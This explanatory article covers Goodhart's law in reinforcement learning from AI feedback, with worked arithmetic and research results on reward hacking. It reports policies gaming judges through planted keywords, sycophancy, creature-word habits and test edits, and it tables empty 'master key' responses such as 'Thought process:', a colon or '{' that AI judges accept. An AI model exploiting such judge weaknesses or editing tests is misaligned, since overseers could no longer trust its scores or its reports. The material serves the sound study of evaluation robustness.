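# Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning from AI feedback: how models exploit the judge that scores them

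## What does it mean to train a model against a judge, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an automatic judge, usually another language model, scores a language model's responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more common. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT's first release, and its main attraction is that AI judgements are cheaper to collect than human ones. Its main weakness is that the judge's score is only a proxy for quality. A response can score well because it is good or because it has some other feature that the judge wrongly rewards, and training reinforces it either way. The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once people turn it into a target.

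The model being trained is the *policy*, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *judge* scores those responses. It can be a rule that counts keywords, a reward model (a neural network that outputs a single number) or a language model with grading instructions. A *verifier* is a judge that checks a response against a reference answer or a written criterion and gives only a yes or a no. The training judge's score is the *proxy reward*, because it stands in for the quality that the designers want. To find out what training really did, experimenters use a stricter *reference judge* that the policy never trains against. The *gold reward* is the score that they treat as true quality, though it too may come from a model.

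### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the last stage of RLHF as starting from a model that can already follow instructions. The trainer samples responses from the model, rates them and updates the model. RLAIF uses the same loop.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?". The policy produces four responses, which differ because it picks each word at random from its own probabilities. The judge gives them 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of ten. The average is 6, so the first response scored above average and the last scored below it. The update adjusts the network's weights so that the word choices in the first response become slightly more probable and those in the last slightly less probable. The trainer then repeats this process many times with other prompts. The update doesn't identify what was good about the first response, so if that response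 was both clearer and longer than the others, the update favours both clarity and length.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, turns each score into an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the response's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. In the example the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the four advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

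Because the formula subtracts the mean, a judge that scores every response three points too high does no harm. Only errors that differ between responses matter. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the scores had been 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9, the advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. So when four responses are about equally good, a tenth of a point for a pleasing tone pushes the policy as hard as two points for substance did before.

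The advantage settles what happens to single responses. The goal of the run as a whole is usually to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give this as the standard form for RLHF, and RLAIF shares it. The symbols are:

- x is a prompt from the training set, and y is a response that the policy gives to it.
- r(x, y) is the judge's score for that response, and E means the average over prompts and responses.
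- π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each response the policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under π than under π_ref, then average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically.
- β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

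If a policy always gives one answer that the starting model gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points, so that answer must score at least 0.46 points above the starting model's average for the change to be worthwhile. The penalty depends only on the policy's distance from the starting model, so it applies at the same rate to an honest improvement and to a trick that exploits the judge.

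### Where the score comes from

Training methods differ more in who or what supplies r than in the loop. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. People are normally no longer involved once reinforcement learning starts, so even RLHF trains the policy against an automatic judge. Wang and colleagues argue that reducing many people's varied, context-dependent preferences to one number gives easy features, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, too much weight in the score.

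RLAIF replaces human annotators with an AI model, which either labels the response pairs used to train a reward model or scores responses directly. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values, and the reward inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic habits.

Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks, for example, whether a response contains a number matching the reference answer or whether code passes its unit tests. These rewards are harder to influence with tone, but they can still be exploited, though people often assume otherwise. A check of the final answer doesn't examine how the policy reached it, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same reward as a proof.

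With rubric rewards, the score comes from a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might give five points for stating the safe dose and three for saying when to see a doctor. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of those it judges to be met. Rubric rewards are better understood as AI feedback than as checkable rewards, and Lambert's book classifies them that way. Although the criteria are explicit, an AI judge still decides whether a vague sentence about dosage meets the criterion.

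### From monetary targets to Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. Britain had changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". His later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains that central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country chose the measure of money supply that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and disorder of 1973–74 might explain some of the breakdowns, but they looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked as targets.

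At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper theory.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability a year earlier. Taken literally, her sentence is too strong for machine learning, where a score usually remains a decent guide for a while after training against it begins.

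The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a law similar to Goodhart's. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he argued that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that the two men made their discoveries independently, Campbell first.

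One of Campbell's cases is very close to training against a judge. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children, and the schools paid them according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching, but that they lost this value when scores became the goal. A policy trained against a judge has the same incentive structure as the contractors, but it needs no intention to cheat, because the training update reinforces whatever raises the score.

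### Four ways for a score to come apart from quality

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard list of four and notes that they often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. A judge's scores contain some error, so choosing the highest scores favors errors that raise the score as well as quality. If a judge scores fifty summaries with a random error of about a point, the top summary is probably good, but its score is probably too high. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).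 If the variances are equal, a summary that scores four points above average is, on average, two points above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because one can discount the score.

On these assumptions, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so regressional Goodhart cannot explain a run in which quality falls. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error with other distributions, and finds that if large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score goes with a *lower* true value among the very highest scores.

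In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs for which the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in the reward model's training examples, so it learned to reward length. The policy then produces answers far longer than any of those examples, and the reward model keeps rewarding the extra length even though it adds nothing. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. They think extremal failures are the main reason gold reward eventually falls in their results.

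Length can also fail as a measure of quality in the *causal* way, even at ordinary lengths. Longer answers tend to be better because including more information increases both length and quality. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant's classroom example is a teacher who changes students' grades without affecting what they have learned.

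*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent that has its own goals and acts with the metric in mind. For a judged language model, examples would be an essay containing a sentence that asks the grader for full marks, or a coding model that edits the tests instead of fixing the program. In 2022 Gao and colleagues left this variant out of their analysis because they judged their models not capable enough for it. That reason applies less well to current models, which Lambert describes exploiting graders, test harnesses and tools in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies his book. Whether each such case is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense is debatable, since a model could find the same trick by trial and error without representing the judge at all.

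### How training can raise the wrong part of the score

A simple sum makes the mechanism easier to see:

score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the designers want. Bias is error that recurs with some feature of the response, such as length, confidence or a particular opening phrase. Noise is error that averages out to zero. If the judge makes fresh random errors each time it scores, they mostly cancel over many training steps and only slow learning. A reward model, however, gives the same text the same score every time, so its random-looking errors repeat and can act like bias over a long run.

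With the noise averaged out, the change in average score equals the change in average quality plus the change in average bias, so the score can rise while quality falls. Suppose a policy answers a question in two styles. The plain style has a quality of 6 and no bias. The confident style has a quality of 5, and the judge overrates it by 2. A group of four with two answers in each style scores 6, 6, 7 and 7, and the GRPO advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Each such update shifts the policy towards the confident style. Once the policy gives only confident answers, the average score has risen from 6.5 to 7 and the average quality has fallen from 5.5 to 5.

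There is a general condition behind this. The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by the exponential of score/β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. As β shrinks and the pressure grows, average quality changes at a rate (per unit of 1/β) equal to the covariance of quality and score among the policy's current responses. Leaving noise aside, that rate is

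Var(quality) + Cov(quality, bias)

The first term is never negative. While the policy's responses still differ a lot in quality, it tends to be the larger term, and training improves quality. Once the plainly bad responses are gone, little variance in quality is left. If the features that the judge overrates also lower quality, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first, in which case quality starts to fall. The average score never falls, because it changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. In the two-style example, the first term is 0.25 and the second is −0.5, so quality falls from the start.

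Something similar happened with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made the model validate almost anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert, citing the company's post-mortem, writes that the training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the other rewards. The judge here was biased toward agreement. Lambert guesses that the click-based reward dominated because reinforcement learning optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve.

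### Judge error, reward hacking and overoptimisation

People often confuse three things that need to be measured differently. The first is the judge's ordinary error, which exists before anyone trains against it. The usual way to measure it is to collect a fixed set of bad responses and calculate the fraction the judge accepts, which is its false-positive rate. A rate of 5% on those responses doesn't guarantee a similar rate on a trained policy's output. If the accepted 5% share a feature, training can make that feature common, and the unchanged judge may then accept most of the bad responses it scores.

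That shift is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises because of the judge's flaws, without the improvement it was supposed to measure. Some theorists use the term only when true reward falls. The wider sense seems more useful for language models, because a rising score with no gain in quality is already a failure and is easy to miss.

In overoptimisation, quality rises with the proxy reward at first, then peaks and declines as training continues. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this rise and fall as one special case of reward gaming. They found it in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments such as grid worlds and no language models. A policy that exploits its judge from the first step, as in the two-style example, does not show this initial rise in quality.

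Overoptimisation is also easy to confuse with overfitting, but the usual test for overfitting will not catch it. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. Lambert points out that an overoptimised policy gets better scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones. Scoring held-out prompts with the training judge will therefore make the run look healthy. Detecting the divergence requires a different judge that does not share the first one's bias.

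## How does a policy learn to exploit a reward for keywords?

A judge that rewards keywords is so simple that we can calculate exactly how training against it changes a policy. Suppose the judge scores an answer 1 if it contains a favoured phrase, such as "it is important to note", and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that 5% of the policy's answers contain the phrase before training. Those answers have an average true quality of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others average 0.6, perhaps because the phrase tends to appear alongside filler.

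### Solving the simplest case

Let p be the share of answers with the phrase and p₀ its starting value, here 0.05. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective, as before, multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. Answers with the phrase score 1 and the others score 0, so the best value of p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the phrase, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). The phrase starts in 5% of answers, which is odds of 1 to 19. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the phrase appears in 28% of answers. With β at 0.2, the multiplier is about 148 and the phrase appears in 89%.

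| | Share with the phrase (= average reward) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.595 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.572 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.511 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

At β = 0.2 the reward has risen almost eighteenfold while quality has fallen by about 14%. The fall is small because answers with the phrase and answers without it differ little in quality, and someone reading a handful of answers could easily miss it. If answers with the phrase had been better, with a quality of 0.7, the same training would have raised quality to nearly 0.7 and then stopped improving it.

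The share of answers that contain the phrase at the optimum depends heavily on the starting share. If only one answer in 10,000 contained the phrase at the start, the optimum at β = 0.2 would make it about 148 times as common, which is still only 1.5% of answers.

The formula describes the final policy but not how training reaches it. Under GRPO with groups of eight answers, about two-thirds of groups at the start contain no answer with the phrase. Every answer in these groups scores 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. In a group with exactly one answer containing the phrase, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. By the time the phrase appears in 40% of answers, fewer than 2% of groups lack it, and nearly every group pushes the policy toward using it. The phrase therefore spreads slowly, then quickly, and levels off when few answers lack it or when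 the KL penalty offsets the reward. GRPO would also move the policy further than the table shows for the same β, because it divides the reward by its standard deviation. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so this at least doubles the reward's weight against the penalty.

### A planted bonus for chosen words

Real AI judges reward quality as well as quirks, which makes it hard to tell what a rising score is made of. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a quirk themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both running on the language model Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the response against a rubric and produces a clean score between 0 and 1. The other looks only for a chosen feature. The policy trains on the combination:

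proxy = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The experimenters log the clean score and the planted bonus separately, so they can see at every step how much of the proxy comes from the bonus. The gap between the proxy and the clean score equals half the share of responses that earn the bonus.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trained with GRPO. In one run, it trained on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and received a bonus for using the word "empower". In another, it answered medical questions from HealthBench and received a bonus for closing phrases that contained "feel free", such as "feel free to ask". Further runs rewarded a rigid output format, a warm conversational tone, or sentences in which the response praised itself.

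In both keyword runs, the proxy score kept rising after a certain step while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the onset of exploitation to when two measures exceed their thresholds together: the gap between the scores and the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. Their gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to between 16% and 24% of responses earning the bonus. Exploitation of "feel free" began at step 91 and of "empower" at step 116. Exploitation of tone began earlier, at step 68 on HealthBench, and of format later, at step 301 on VerInstruct. Exploitation of self-praise began at step 478 on VerInstruct and step 460 on HealthBench. Features that accompanied good answers early in training tended to be exploited sooner.

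Once the policy had started using "feel free", the phrase spread quickly, from 20% of responses at step 93 to 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. This is the steep middle of the curve that the simple example predicts. A smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the onset to step 133, and a bonus of 1.0 brought it forward to step 70.

Two of the eight combinations of task and bonus produced no exploitation. The policy never picked up the warm tone on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench, and the two scores stayed close together. The researchers suspect that both features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but they didn't test it.

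They then tested the models from the VerInstruct runs on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and those from the medical runs on HealthBench.

| Reward used in training | IFBench score (trained on VerInstruct) | HealthBench score (trained on HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Clean score + word bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
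| Clean score + self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Clean score + format bonus | 27.3 | no exploitation |
| Clean score + tone bonus | no exploitation | 43.2 |

The "empower" model ended up worse than before training. The "feel free" model improved by 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 for clean training. The "empower" model may have done worse because forcing the word into a text can break an instruction about wording, whereas a friendly closing sentence leaves the medical advice above it intact. These are single runs of a small model, so the direction of the losses is more reliable than their exact size.

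On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses an AI judge, the "empower" model scored 9.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues think some of the learned habits may raise scores from that judge too. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have preferred the model that had learned to exploit its reward.

CHERRL's bonus is deliberate and large, equal to half the full range of the clean score. The experiment therefore shows what a policy does with such a bias, but not how often real judges have one. The clean score also comes from a language model, although it differed by only 0.095 on average from the scores two of the researchers gave a sample by hand.

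### Rewarding words that a good answer needs

"Empower" has little to do with most tasks, so a better list of words might solve the problem. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model extract keywords from a good reference answer to each prompt. The keywords made up about 15% of the reference and covered the facts and concepts an answer should contain. The reward also used small programs to check style, such as length and formatting.

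The obvious way to score content is by coverage, the percentage of the keywords that appear in the response. When Jiang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, the policy wrote excessively long answers to fit in more keywords. It averaged 17.8 over five benchmarks, compared with 31.1 under the scoring rule they preferred. Although the keywords were relevant and well chosen, rewarding coverage did no better than removing the content reward and keeping only the style checks, which averaged 18.1.

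Their preferred rule lists the keywords in order, finds the longest sequence that the response and the reference share, and divides its length by that of the longer keyword list. Suppose the reference explains why ice floats with the keywords "hydrogen bonds", "lattice", "less dense" and "float". An answer that uses each keyword once in the same order scores 4/4. An answer that repeats the explanation three times has twelve keyword matches, but only four can count towards the shared sequence, so it scores 4/12. Coverage would give both answers full marks.

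The rule can penalize a good answer for putting the keywords in a different order from the reference. For example, an answer might begin with the conclusion, "Ice floats because it is less dense, since hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice." Only two of its keywords are in the reference's order, so it scores 2/4. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three references and taking the best match for each key point. Their comparison changes how both order and repetition are treated, so we can't tell from it which change did more to stop the padding.

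A judge can reward keywords even when nobody has given it a list of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that checked contract clauses for compliance problems and explained its findings. An AI judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. A second AI model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the checking system's prompt, and the versions that scored best were kept. The judge put a lot of weight on certain standard terms and failed at least one correct explanation because it lacked the expected phrase.

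The optimiser found a prompt that made the system open every explanation with a boilerplate preamble full of the rewarded keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the system's precision in finding defects didn't change.

No model's weights changed in this process, so the effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Proposing variations and keeping whatever the judge scores highly is enough. The evidence is weaker than CHERRL's, since it comes from one engineer's account of a production system whose compliance tests had fewer than twenty cases each. But a jump of 57 points is large even for tests of that size, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish it from a real improvement.

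### How ChatGPT came to talk about goblins

OpenAI, a much larger developer, found the same kind of bias in its own training. *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces a verbal habit through several generations of the company's models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

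Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and they were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. With this personality, "Nerdy", the model was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore nearly eighty times as common, per response, with the Nerdy personality as without it.

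The prompt only partly explained the model's use of "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing either word with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher. It was intended to favor playful outputs, and a creature metaphor was apparently an easy way to sound playful.

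The habit also appeared where the reward did not apply. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The same network weights produce both kinds of response, so an update made for one can change the other. For example, if a creature word goes from appearing in 10% of Nerdy responses to 20%, it might go from 0.1% to 0.2% of other responses. That increase is hard to notice in any one conversation, but it affects many responses across ChatGPT's traffic.

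The habit reached the next model through its training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. A habit learned from a faulty reward can therefore outlast the reward if the model's outputs are used to train other models.

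OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. So for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI addressed the problem in the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt included two instructions not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

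This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it infers the spread beyond the Nerdy personality from two trends that rose together, not from a controlled experiment. The audit of the reward is stronger evidence because it compared outputs for the same task, though the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. It also isn't obvious that any particular answer was bad. One goblin can be charming, as OpenAI says, and the problem was that they appeared in so many answers. A judge that scores responses one at a time cannot penalise a phrase for appearing in too many of them.

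### Why matching a whole reference text can work

All this might suggest that any reward based on matching words is hopeless. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found otherwise. They trained models on BLEU, an old metric from machine translation that counts matching strings of words and has no understanding of meaning. BLEU compares a response with a reference text in two ways:

- It calculates what fraction of the response's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four fractions in a geometric mean. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference.
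- If the response is shorter than the reference, it multiplies the result by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the response's. A response half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score.

Chang and colleagues used GRPO on 5,000 prompts to compare BLEU and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU raised the average score over four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the reward model's 45.9. Training with random rewards reached only 35.3, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure alone. The reward model did better than BLEU on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 36.2 to 33.8, while BLEU did slightly better on Llama-3.1-8B, 32.2 to 31.6.

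AI judges scored all four benchmarks, so the researchers also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. Both percentages include ties, and both raters were co-authors, so the result supports little more than the claim that the answers were comparable. An automatic check of factual accuracy favoured the BLEU-trained model on two of three question sets and found no clear difference on the third.

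After BLEU training, the 3B model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!". But fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so using it would rarely have raised the BLEU score, and models trained with the reward model came to use "Sure!" in a similar way. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency already latent in the Qwen models. An increase in a word's frequency during training therefore doesn't prove that the judge rewards it. Testing this requires comparing the judge's scores for responses with and without the word, as OpenAI did for goblins.

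Jiang and colleagues had less success with BLEU. In their tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 23.8 when trained with BLEU as the reward, compared with 28.8 with a reward model and 26.7 with supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples. They chose their prompts at random, whereas Chang and colleagues trained on the prompts where the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores, which may explain part of the difference. BLEU still did better than keyword coverage, which averaged 17.8 on the same model and benchmarks even with the style checks.

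BLEU has an advantage over a keyword list because it constrains more of the response. A keyword list ignores everything between the keywords, whereas BLEU counts every word of the response in its denominator. If a policy doubles a response's length with words that match nothing, its score roughly halves. BLEU also counts matches of longer word sequences, which rewards putting words together the way the reference does. The reference changes with each prompt, and the policy never sees it during training. The policy can learn to write "feel free" everywhere, but no single phrase will raise its score much across thousands of different references. Its most reliable way to score higher is to write what a good answer to that prompt would contain.

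Keyword coverage and BLEU differ most clearly at the maximum score. A response containing only the keywords earns full coverage, as do many other bad responses. Almost the only way to get a perfect BLEU score is to reproduce the reference, which is a good answer if the reference was well chosen.

BLEU's agreement with human preferences depends on the quality of its references. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed with people's choices between two responses over 72% of the time when the references came from the strongest models. With references from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer response (65.1%). BLEU also agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different from each other. A wrong answer can look almost the same as a right one. In a hundred-word response, changing "6.1 billion"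 to "7.1 billion" breaks one single-word match and at most nine longer matches, so BLEU barely falls even though the answer is now wrong.

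## Which surface features make an AI judge accept an empty or wrong answer?

A language model is better than BLEU at judging an answer with one wrong digit. If the reference answer is "6.1 billion", it will usually reject "7.1 billion" and accept "6,100 million". But language models have accepted responses containing only a colon, a brace or the words "Thought process:".

A judge can accept an empty or wrong answer because its verdict is a prediction of the next word. The judge receives one text containing its instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response, and continues it with a word such as YES or NO. Its instructions are to compare the response with the reference answer, but nothing in the network guarantees that this comparison will determine the output. In the text that language models learn from, correct solutions tend to open with stock phrases, use headings and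 sound confident. Any of these features can make YES more probable, even when the answer is wrong or missing.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of effect inside the network. They added cues to answers, such as the label "GPT-2:" in front or a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful, without changing the answers' content. In the three open models whose activations they examined, each kind of cue shifted the activations in a consistent direction. Adding that shift to an answer with no cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from a cued answer restored the original score. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The subtraction test used only unflattering cues, so the experiment is weaker evidence that surface features can get an empty answer accepted than that they can change a score.

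### A run that collapsed into "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which the model learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted. The researchers were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the KL divergence from the starting model surged. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

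The run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient β was only 0.01. If the starting model gave the bare phrase once in a million responses, the penalty for always giving it would be 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14 points on the raw reward scale, while the reward for the phrase was about 0.9.

To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, which they call "master keys". Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and the other three were the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives false-positive rates averaged over the ten strings for one set of mixed-subject questions and three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (grade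 school), MATH (high school) and AIME (competition level). The last column gives the highest rate for any one string on any dataset.

| Judge | Mixed subjects | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
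| o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

The averages hide large differences between strings and subjects, so a judge that looks safe in one test can fail often in another. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K problems but a comma on only 0.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but on none of the mixed-subject questions. General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems and a full stop on none.

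Ordinary accuracy tests gave little warning of the collapse. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that have a reference answer. Such benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can tell right attempts from wrong ones, but a policy in training can also produce responses that don't attempt the problem.

### Why a judge with the reference answer can accept a colon

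Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. They had seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, a judge that can solve the problem should accept almost any response, and removing the question from the prompt should reduce false positives. When they removed it, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH.

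The explanation fits other results less well. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, removing the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. And Llama 3 70B accepted empty responses most often on AIME, where most problems were too hard for it to solve.

Judges can also rely on their own knowledge when they are supposed to compare two texts. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against the reference provided. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The judges' errors were mostly wrongful rejections, often of responses that plainly matched the new reference. The loss in accuracy nearly vanished when the replacement matched the judge's own answer.

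All the judges in the table are now dated. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Newer models do better, though not on everything. GPT-5 lost less than three points in each of Lee and colleagues' tests. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested fourteen kinds of empty or manipulative answer on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the others. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% but accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. The brace was not among Zhao and colleagues' ten strings, so a test using their list could have missed this weakness.

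### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer by fixed rules, so an opening phrase can't influence it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such programs are. They collected 8,000 model responses to mathematics problems, used GPT-4o to label them as right or wrong, and tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on the responses from one strong model. About 99% or more of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but they accepted only 78% to 95% of the right answers, depending on the verifier and the dataset. One rejected answer was 45°, which equals the reference answer of π/4. On a broader set of science questions, the best of the three verifiers accepted 58% of the right answers.

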